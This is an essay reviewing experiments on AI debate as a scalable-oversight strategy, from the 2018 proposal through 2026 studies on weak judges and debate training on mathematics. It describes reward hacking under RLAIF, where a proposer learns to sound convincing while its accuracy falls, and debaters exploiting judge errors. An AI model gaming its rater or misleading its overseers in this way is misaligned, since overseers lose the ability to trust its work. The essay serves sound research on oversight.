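# What the experiments on AI debate imply for debate as an alignment strategy

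## What does debate promise, and what would count as evidence that it works?

Debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose work people cannot fully check on their own. It is one of several methods for supervising such systems, known as scalable oversight. Two AIs argue about a question, a judge decides which of them won, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

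### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly on ratings of their outputs. The ratings come from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from another model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Training shifts the model towards the kind of output that scored well, so its quality is limited by the rater's ability to tell good work from bad.

Suppose a homeowner asks a roofer whether her roof needs replacing. The roofer climbs up, says yes, and explains that the boards are rotten. She can't climb up herself, so she can judge only the explanation. If she pays a bonus for explanations that satisfy her, she will get satisfying ones. Many will be true, because the truth is often easy to explain, but a roofer who convincingly describes a sound roof as rotten earns the same bonus. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*,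 Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the general problem: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

For some tasks, a developer can avoid using the rater. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer checker supplies the reward. For example, a program might compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, described the default plan for other tasks, which is to train models where checkers exist, use them where checkers don't, and hope this works. Training on approval will probably produce something worse than scattered errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human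 reviewers are least likely to catch.

### The 2018 proposal

Suppose the homeowner hires a second roofer and pays only the one who convinces her. If the first claims the boards are rotten, the second can bring down a dry one. She can recognise a dry board even though she still knows nothing about roofs. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a public summary of the proposal, similarly compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

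In the simplest version of the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model plays against itself and so faces a better opponent as it improves.

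Each agent in this game may argue for whichever answer it expects to win with, so neither has to lie, unlike in a school debating contest or in many of the later experiments, where researchers assign one side the wrong answer. Debate therefore depends on the true answer being the one more likely to win. The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it presents as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. If it holds, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and the resulting agents must be about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip debate.

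Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice, and an agent that abandons its line (Alice switching to Hawaii, say) loses. Irving and colleagues therefore think that short debates could settle questions whose full justification is enormous, because if both players are strong, the line of argument they choose is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from one game between them, even if the amateur could not have assessed any single move.

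The idea can be made more exact with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the human judge with a simple, reliable program that runs in a reasonable number of steps ("polynomial time"). Working alone, this program can solve the class of problems called P. If one powerful AI gives it answers with supporting evidence to check, it can handle the class NP. If two powerful AIs debate in front of it, both play perfectly, and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, it can decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

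For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and the judge can add, subtract and test one number for primality, but has no time to test a trillion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice splits that half again, and after about forty splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. Alice loses if her total is false, so her best move is to give the true total at the start.

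The theorem's conditions are severe, and Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to find out. Real debaters have limits, and later researchers found that an argument can contain a flaw that neither side can locate (an obfuscated argument), so the debate can't narrow down to it. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake at the final step and is never flattered, bored or prejudiced.

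### The image experiment

The paper reports one quantitative experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one named the true digit while the other named a false one. They took turns revealing six pixels in total, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, and a judge trained on four, accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% with debate. If anything, these figures understate the honest debater's success, because it had to beat all nine possible lies about an image for that image to count as a win.

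The honest debater's win rate depended heavily on the liar having to name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, the liar won whenever the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The experiment is a neat demonstration of the game, but it provides little evidence about training, because neither debater learned anything. A search program tried thousands of move sequences against the fixed judge and chose the best. The debaters could select pixels but could not fake them, whereas most of what a debater says in words could be false. The comparison is with random pixels, so some of the improvement may come from choosing informative pixels, which doesn't require an opponent. The authors did not report a condition in which one player chose all the pixels.

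### Training a model and letting a model argue

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. After training, the model can give its opening answer without debating it. The hope is that a model that repeatedly lost debates when it gave false answers will have learned not to give them.

Most experiments since then have left this step out. Researchers take finished models, instruct them to argue, and record whether the judge picks the right answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, approximated training with best-of-N, which takes less compute. It means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that the judge, or a model standing in for it, scores highest. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that work with finished models, including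 their own, gives little evidence about debate as a training method. Later experiments used reinforcement learning with capable modern debaters. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems.

A finished model told to defend a falsehood uses whatever skill it already has, and it may lie poorly because its developers have usually trained it to be honest. Training a model to win debates rewards whatever persuades the particular judge. If judges favour long answers or a confident tone, the debaters will learn to write at length or sound confident. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right is called judge hacking. Debate can look good in an experiment with finished models simply because nobody has yet trained the debaters to hack the judge. It can also look bad because models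 that have never practised debating are clumsy at it. So I would not draw strong conclusions from such an experiment in either direction.

Debate has a second use, for which finished models are the right test. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes oversight used to train a model from oversight used to catch false statements when the model is in use. A company could run debates over a deployed model's answers without training on the verdicts. This would be useful, but it is a smaller promise than the one made in 2018.

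### Gaps and baselines

To imitate supervising a stronger system, an experimenter has to put the judge at a disadvantage. The disadvantage can be an information gap, where the debaters see a text or other evidence that the judge cannot. The image experiment worked this way, and Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The disadvantage can also be a capability gap, where the judge sees the same material but is less able to reason about it than the debaters are.

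Evidence that debate helps when the judge has less information than the debaters (an information gap) may not carry over to cases where the judge reasons less well than they do (a capability gap). When the judge cannot see a story, debaters help by quoting the relevant passages, which is different from helping someone follow difficult reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) draws this distinction and studies the capability gap, using code and logic puzzles that the judge can read in full. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a critic assesses it and may agree. Future systems will presumably both know more and reason better than their supervisors. The capability gap seems to me the more telling test, because a supervisor can ask to see a missing document but cannot become better at reasoning by asking.

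The other choice is what to compare debate with. The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge decides without help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which one AI (or, in part of the study, one person) argues unopposed for one answer. The experimenter assigns that answer, and it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

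An invented example shows how much this matters. A researcher asks a judge whether each of a hundred leases lets the tenant leave in June without a penalty, and half of them do. The judge cannot see the leases and, unaided, gets 50 right by guessing. An AI consultant convinces her 90% of the time when it defends the right answer and 60% of the time when it defends the wrong one. If it is assigned the right answer for half the leases and the wrong answer for the other half, she gets 65 right (45 plus 20). If it chooses which answer to defend, it picks the right one for 90 leases. She accepts 81 of those answers and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so she gets 85 right. With two debaters she gets 80 right. Suppose she would also get 80 right by reading the leases herself.

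| What debate (80 right) is compared with | Judge right | Apparent benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, lease hidden | 50 | +30 |
| Consultancy | 65 | +15 |
| Direct answering, lease in hand | 80 | 0 |
| Open consultancy | 85 | −5 |

The debates are the same in every row. In real experiments, too, the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88% accuracy with debate, which is 28 points above direct answering but only 10 above consultancy. Model judges reached 76%, which is 28 points above direct answering and 22 above consultancy.

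Researchers disagree about which baseline debate should be compared with. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where the AI sounds equally sure whether or not it is right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought it was probably a weak baseline. A judge who hears both sides should do better than one who, half of the time, hears only the wrong side. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use the open version instead. He reasoned that if the expert can make a better case for the true answer than for the false one, training it to convince will push even a scheming expert towards the truth, without an opponent. A reply to his post disputed that condition. An AI can produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one of them might accept either,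 whereas debate sets the two against each other.

Open consultancy is also a flawed yardstick, because it overrates any judge who simply trusts a good model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the AI. It would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, yet it contains no oversight. They propose to measure the AI's incentive to be truthful instead: the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for that. If the percentages in the lease example stand in for probabilities, consultancy scores log 0.9 − log 0.6, about 0.41, and debate scores log 0.8 − log 0.2, about 1.39. Debate therefore gives the AI a much stronger reason to be honest, even though it lost to open consultancy by five leases.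 Of the ten leases that the AI gets wrong, which are the cases that matter for training, the judge catches four in open consultancy and would catch eight in debate if her 80% accuracy holds there.

### Five claims

Beyond a judge who does well in one experiment, debate needs roughly the following to work as an alignment strategy, in increasing order of difficulty.

1. Debate makes judges more accurate.
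2. The gain survives when debaters are optimised to win.
3. Training under debate makes the answers themselves better.
4. This holds on fuzzy tasks, which have no automatic check of correctness, such as judging a research plan.
5. It holds as the debaters far outgrow the judge.

Convincing evidence for the first claim would be that debate outperforms direct answering and open consultancy when the judge is less capable than the AI, especially when the AI is wrong. The choice of judge also matters. Most experiments use a weaker model in place of a person, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

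The second is where the 2018 proposal could fail most embarrassingly, by producing excellent persuaders. Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves. Researchers can test it by making the debaters better at winning, through best-of-N sampling or training, and measuring whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls.

The third claim needs its own measurement because a judge can become more accurate without the model's answers changing. The natural test is to train one model with debate and a similar one with plain RLAIF, then score both models' opening answers on tasks with known solutions. An RLVR run provides an upper reference point, since it shows roughly what the model could learn from a perfect judge.

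Developers would want debate for fuzzy tasks, which lack known solutions. An experimenter can instead rely on experts with far more time than the judge, or plant errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the debates expose. Debate may also suit these tasks poorly. Whether a research plan is good may depend on twenty weak, overlapping considerations, and a debate that follows one line of argument may never weigh them together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies combining correlated evidence as a problem that existing protocols, including debate, have not solved.

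Experiments alone cannot establish the fifth claim. Researchers can pair the same debaters with weaker and weaker judges and plot how accuracy changes, but they have to extrapolate beyond the widest gap in ability they have tested. The case for debate beyond that gap must rest partly on theory, as it does in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), and nobody has yet shown that the theory's assumptions about debaters and judges hold.

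## Does debate help a judge reach the right answer?

Written arguments did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early studies, according to a later review by Kenton and colleagues. Parrish and colleagues ran both studies in 2022. People argued over questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice comprehension questions about long texts, and other people judged. One study allowed each side a single argument, and the other allowed two turns.

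### When the judge cannot see the text

A year later, Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit with questions from the same collection. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Only the debaters could read the science fiction story behind each question, so judges began almost every debate close to 50–50. In each turn a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. A round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

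When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They thought GPT-4 might not have argued well enough to help judges in debate or lied well enough to mislead them in consultancy, and that they might not have put enough effort into its instructions.

Khan and colleagues' best debater was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N sampling, which generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the best one. With model judges, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between answering without the story and answering after reading it.

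They also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They made 20 debaters out of four models by varying the amount of best-of-N sampling and self-revision, had them debate each other, and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge picked the right answer, because extra persuasiveness helped the side defending the truth more than its opponent. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

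This is encouraging for the 2018 proposal, which needs persuasion and truth to go together, but best-of-N is only a stand-in for training.

### Finding evidence or weighing arguments

These successes may come more from debaters finding evidence than from judges reasoning better. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. If one debater quotes a line in which he orders the crew to fetch the pumps, and the other has no comparable quote, the judge can choose with very little reasoning.

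Khan and colleagues tested which parts of a debate helped the judge. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did best when debaters could submit only quotes, worse when they could add arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The arguments mostly helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Of the human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly.

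An opponent is still useful for finding key evidence. In consultancy, 74% of the human judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater would have had a strong reason to present it. But a verified quote is unusually convenient evidence, because the judge can trust it without understanding the rest of the story. Someone checking a proof or a research plan has no equivalent way to verify each step of the reasoning.

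Kenton and colleagues found that every judge model, including the weakest, did better when it read the text than when it judged a debate about it. The information-gap results therefore support debate mainly where the supervisor can trust an excerpt but can't read the whole source, such as an archive of a million pages.

Khan and colleagues also tried debate without hidden text, and the benefit largely disappeared. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best simple way of questioning the model on nine of ten question sets. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 copies on a broad set of exam questions, which the researchers blamed on its poor ability to deliberate. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive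 case.

### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues studied the capability gap on a larger scale. They used 128 questions from each of nine collections, with two possible answers per question. Three collections involved a text hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included school mathematics, formal logic, university-level exams and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

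Debate beat ordinary consultancy on these tasks too, but its advantage over direct answering depended on the judge. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than on its own.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was exactly as capable as the debaters, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative about scalable oversight, and conclude that debate gave these judges little or no benefit. The one positive result is weak evidence because it was one of many comparisons.

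The researchers read the transcripts of 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly, 12 of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge may make such errors because developers train models heavily on answering questions and hardly at all on judging debates. If so, some practice at judging could help.

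Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it has chosen. In open debate, one model defends the answer it would have given anyway, and its opponent has to defend the other answer. On the tasks without hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept whatever answer the consultant had chosen. In open debate, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

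Overall accuracy hides this tradeoff because most of the model's answers were right, including 84% on the text-only tasks. If debate causes a judge to reject an extra 5% of the right answers on those tasks, the judge makes about four more errors per hundred verdicts and has to catch an extra 26% of the wrong answers to make up for them. The tradeoff could still be well worth making in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Kenton and colleagues therefore saw open debate as less likely than open consultancy to amplify a model's mistakes.

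They found much less support for the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on tasks with hidden text, but on the other text-only tasks, debaters had nearly the same ratings and nearly the same effect on judges' accuracy. Best-of-N sampling did not substantially change accuracy.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a smaller experiment that combined both gaps. A less capable judge heard debates about invented subjects, and the experiment varied how much the judge knew about them. It found that debate can leave a judge worse off when the judge can check only some of what it hears.

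### A critic that is free to agree

The strongest positive result for the capability gap comes from Elasky and colleagues (May 2026). Their critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend an answer it judges wrong. They compare this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, for which hidden test cases determine whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it exactly to a new one. The researchers paired five debaters with weaker judges.

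The judges' scores are reported as macro-F1, which makes the gains look larger than accuracy would. The F1 score for the verdict "correct" combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that receive that verdict. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "incorrect". If 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge calls all 100 correct, its accuracy is 75% but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because its F1 score for "incorrect" is zero.

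In the table below, a gain of 14 points means macro-F1 rose by 0.14. The other figures are percentages of all verdicts, with consultancy first and debate second.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge wrong | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5 → 12.1 | 16.0 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 19.2 → 8.3 | 18.3 → 8.3 |
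| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30.3 → 19.3 | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1 → 16.9 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6 → 22.4 | 13.3 → 14.9 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. They come almost entirely from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. For example, the larger Qwen proposer was wrong on about 26% of the programming problems. Its judge caught roughly two-fifths of those wrong answers after consultancy and two-thirds after debate, and it rejected no more right answers after debate than after consultancy.

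The team also described the work in a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Its June revision added mathematics problems, which supported the same conclusion. In the comments, a reader objected that macro-F1 can rate one random guesser far above another simply because the two say "correct" at different rates. This criticism is fair, but the error rates in the table largely address it. In the three successful pairings, the judge's overall error rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. The debate judges also did much better than a judge who accepted every answer, who would have been wrong on 26% to 40% of the problems.

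One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) from a given number of points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, saw that they worked, and endorsed the program. When the critic pointed out that the program's lower limit on the total was wrong, the judge tried a new case with three points and a total of three, worked out that the smallest possible total was five, and rejected the program.

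In a failed debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic also found a real bug that made the program give the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such line, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

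Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better. To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. In the successful pairings, judges had done such work in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate, as if it had left the checking to the critic.

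The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone does not explain when debate works.

The conditions are only a hypothesis, because Elasky and colleagues derived them from the same five pairings the conditions are meant to explain. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary. The researchers acknowledge that general ability might explain the pattern equally well, since two of the three successes involved the most capable models and a different kind of task. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points.

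The size of the gain is uncertain too. The judge's original instructions on the programming problems were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. With simpler instructions, the gain from debate for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers regard the lower figure as more reliable. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains might also shrink. With the original instructions but a judge as large as the debaters, the gain on the programming problems was 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Debate scored about the same in every case, and the gain shrank because the judge did better without debate.

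The forum post restates the condition as a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach. If stronger judges also gain less, this suggests that debate helps only judges within a limited range, weak enough to need the critic but strong enough to follow its criticism. Kenton and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, since debate reduced the accuracy of both their weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters.

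### One critique or a whole debate

Most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and this critique performed about as well as one that read the full debate, and the two judges agreed on 94% to 99% of verdicts. On the programming problems with the larger Qwen models, using only the first critique cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with about 6 cents for the full debate. More text from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit. Adding a second consultant with its own answer made no significant difference with the larger Qwen models and made the judge worse with the smaller ones.

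Earlier experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and letting human judges ask questions between rounds did not help.

In these experiments, the judge could usually get what it needed from one objection. This is awkward for the theory, which relies on many rounds to narrow a question down (about forty in the prime numbers example). The results therefore support asking for a second opinion much more than they support the full debate game. Longer exchanges might still be useful for training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test that.

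A more serious problem is that a critic might try to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 score came within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect acquired the critic's ability to spot errors, which is useful if the critic is trying to be accurate. One commenter on the forum post said the set-up resembled an elaborate grader more than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They used finished models and did not train the critics to win. The experiments therefore show that a weak judge can benefit from the help of a better-informed model, but they do not test whether it could resist one that was trying to deceive it.

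### People who can simply trust the model

The capability-gap experiments so far all used models as judges. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 people on hard two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw AI-written arguments for both answers. GPT-3.5 alone got 75% right, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for those who also saw the arguments. The arguments may have helped a little, but participants would have done at least as well by accepting GPT-3.5's answer every time.

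Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model. The researchers suggest that many of them answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on everything else. Doing this raises accuracy, but people who do it catch none of the model's mistakes on subjects they know nothing about, which are the mistakes scalable oversight is meant to catch.

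In the main experiment, 106 freelancers could research the model's answers online, and half of them also received AI-written guidance on what to look up. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results apply to these simple methods and provide little evidence about longer debates. Recchia studies those in a separate paper, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, an experiment on spotting sabotaged research also found no benefit from debate.

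### Why the results differ

Debate may help when the debaters give the judge information that it lacks and can check, which would explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In the hidden-text experiments, a verified quote meets both conditions. On graduate-level science, Khan and colleagues' debaters had too little to offer the judge. On Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, a debater often raised the right objection, but the judge could not use it. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, the critic made useful points and the judge could test them.

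The rules probably explain some of the rest. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the opponent had to attack the first model's answer even when it was right, and judges rejected more right answers as a result. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree, and their judges caught more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But the two studies used different tasks and models nearly two years apart, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rules.

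Faulty answer keys can also produce misleading results. In an earlier experiment by Elasky's team, debate seemed to make judges much less accurate. They endorsed 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task described a date range that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten dates and the judge agreed with them, but the benchmark counted all three as wrong.

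In pilot debates about mathematics, a critic once approved a correct final number without examining the doubtful step it depended on. A researcher grading against an answer key would count this as a success for debate.

Some of the conflicts remain unexplained. Parrish and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both used human debaters and questions from the same collection, but only Michael and colleagues found a benefit. Their debaters were experienced, their exchanges were longer, and their judges could ask questions, any of which might explain the difference. It is also unclear why gpt-oss-120B did no better as a critic than a model a sixth of its size did as a judge. Model judges may also already know some of the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points out that accuracy after a debate can reflect this knowledge unless researchers measure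 the judge's beliefs beforehand.

The results are hardest to reconcile on the question of honesty. When Kenton and colleagues forced a debater to oppose the first model's answer, judges' overall accuracy improved little or not at all. The clear gains came when Elasky and colleagues let the critic give its honest assessment, but debate is supposed to work even when the AIs are inclined to mislead the judge.

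## Does training models to debate make their answers better?

Debaters trained to win have an incentive to mislead the judge, which the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study did not have. The first researchers to train debaters wanted to know whether a judge could still find the right answer when the models had practised persuading it.

### Practising persuasion

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt by Anthropic to train models to debate. Versions of Claude 2 debated QuALITY questions about stories the judge could not see, and each debater wrote one argument without reading its opponent's. Reinforcement learning made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when the team also trained the judge on the correct answers.

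Arnesen, Rein and Michael had more success with debaters built on Llama3-8B, a small open model, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They again used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to judge, using verdicts from earlier debate studies, partly because the ordinary version sided with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time.

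During training, a debater wrote two versions of each speech. The program continued the debate to the end from each version and compared how confident the judge was in that debater's answer. Training then made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident. This step did not use the correct answer.

The model's win rate against its own earlier and later versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve.

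The debaters seem to have learned something useful. A fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before this training. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well when an untrained GPT-4o was the judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned the original judge's particular weaknesses.

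Having an opponent who could reply made little difference. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when it read two unopposed cases side by side, and 68% with ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's benefit over consultancy came from seeing the case for both answers. One-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates.

So training debaters to be persuasive doesn't necessarily make the judge less accurate, at least when the debaters can quote a text hidden from the judge. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was a much stronger model than the debaters, so its handicap was not reasoning ability. The experiment also didn't test whether training improves a model's own answers, because the researchers assigned the answers that the debaters defended.

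### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, tests the answers directly. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One round of training worked as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
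2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept it, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

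A single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and was trained in both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was then supervising a more accurate model.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge read the solution without a critique, and used RLVR as an upper reference point. In the debate and RLAIF runs, they used the answer key only for measurement.

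They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. A score of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. With TP and TN for the numbers of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN for the numbers of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, the formula is:

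(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An invented example shows why they preferred correlation to accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of those and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85%, and the correlation between its verdicts and whether the answers are correct is 0.58. The proposer then learns to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct answers but rejects only 3 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 77%, while the correlation falls to 0.24.

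Something like this happened under RLAIF. The proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

### Two more correct answers in a hundred

On held-out problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with RLAIF, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between RLAIF and RLVR, or about 45% of the gap, which is the researchers' headline result.

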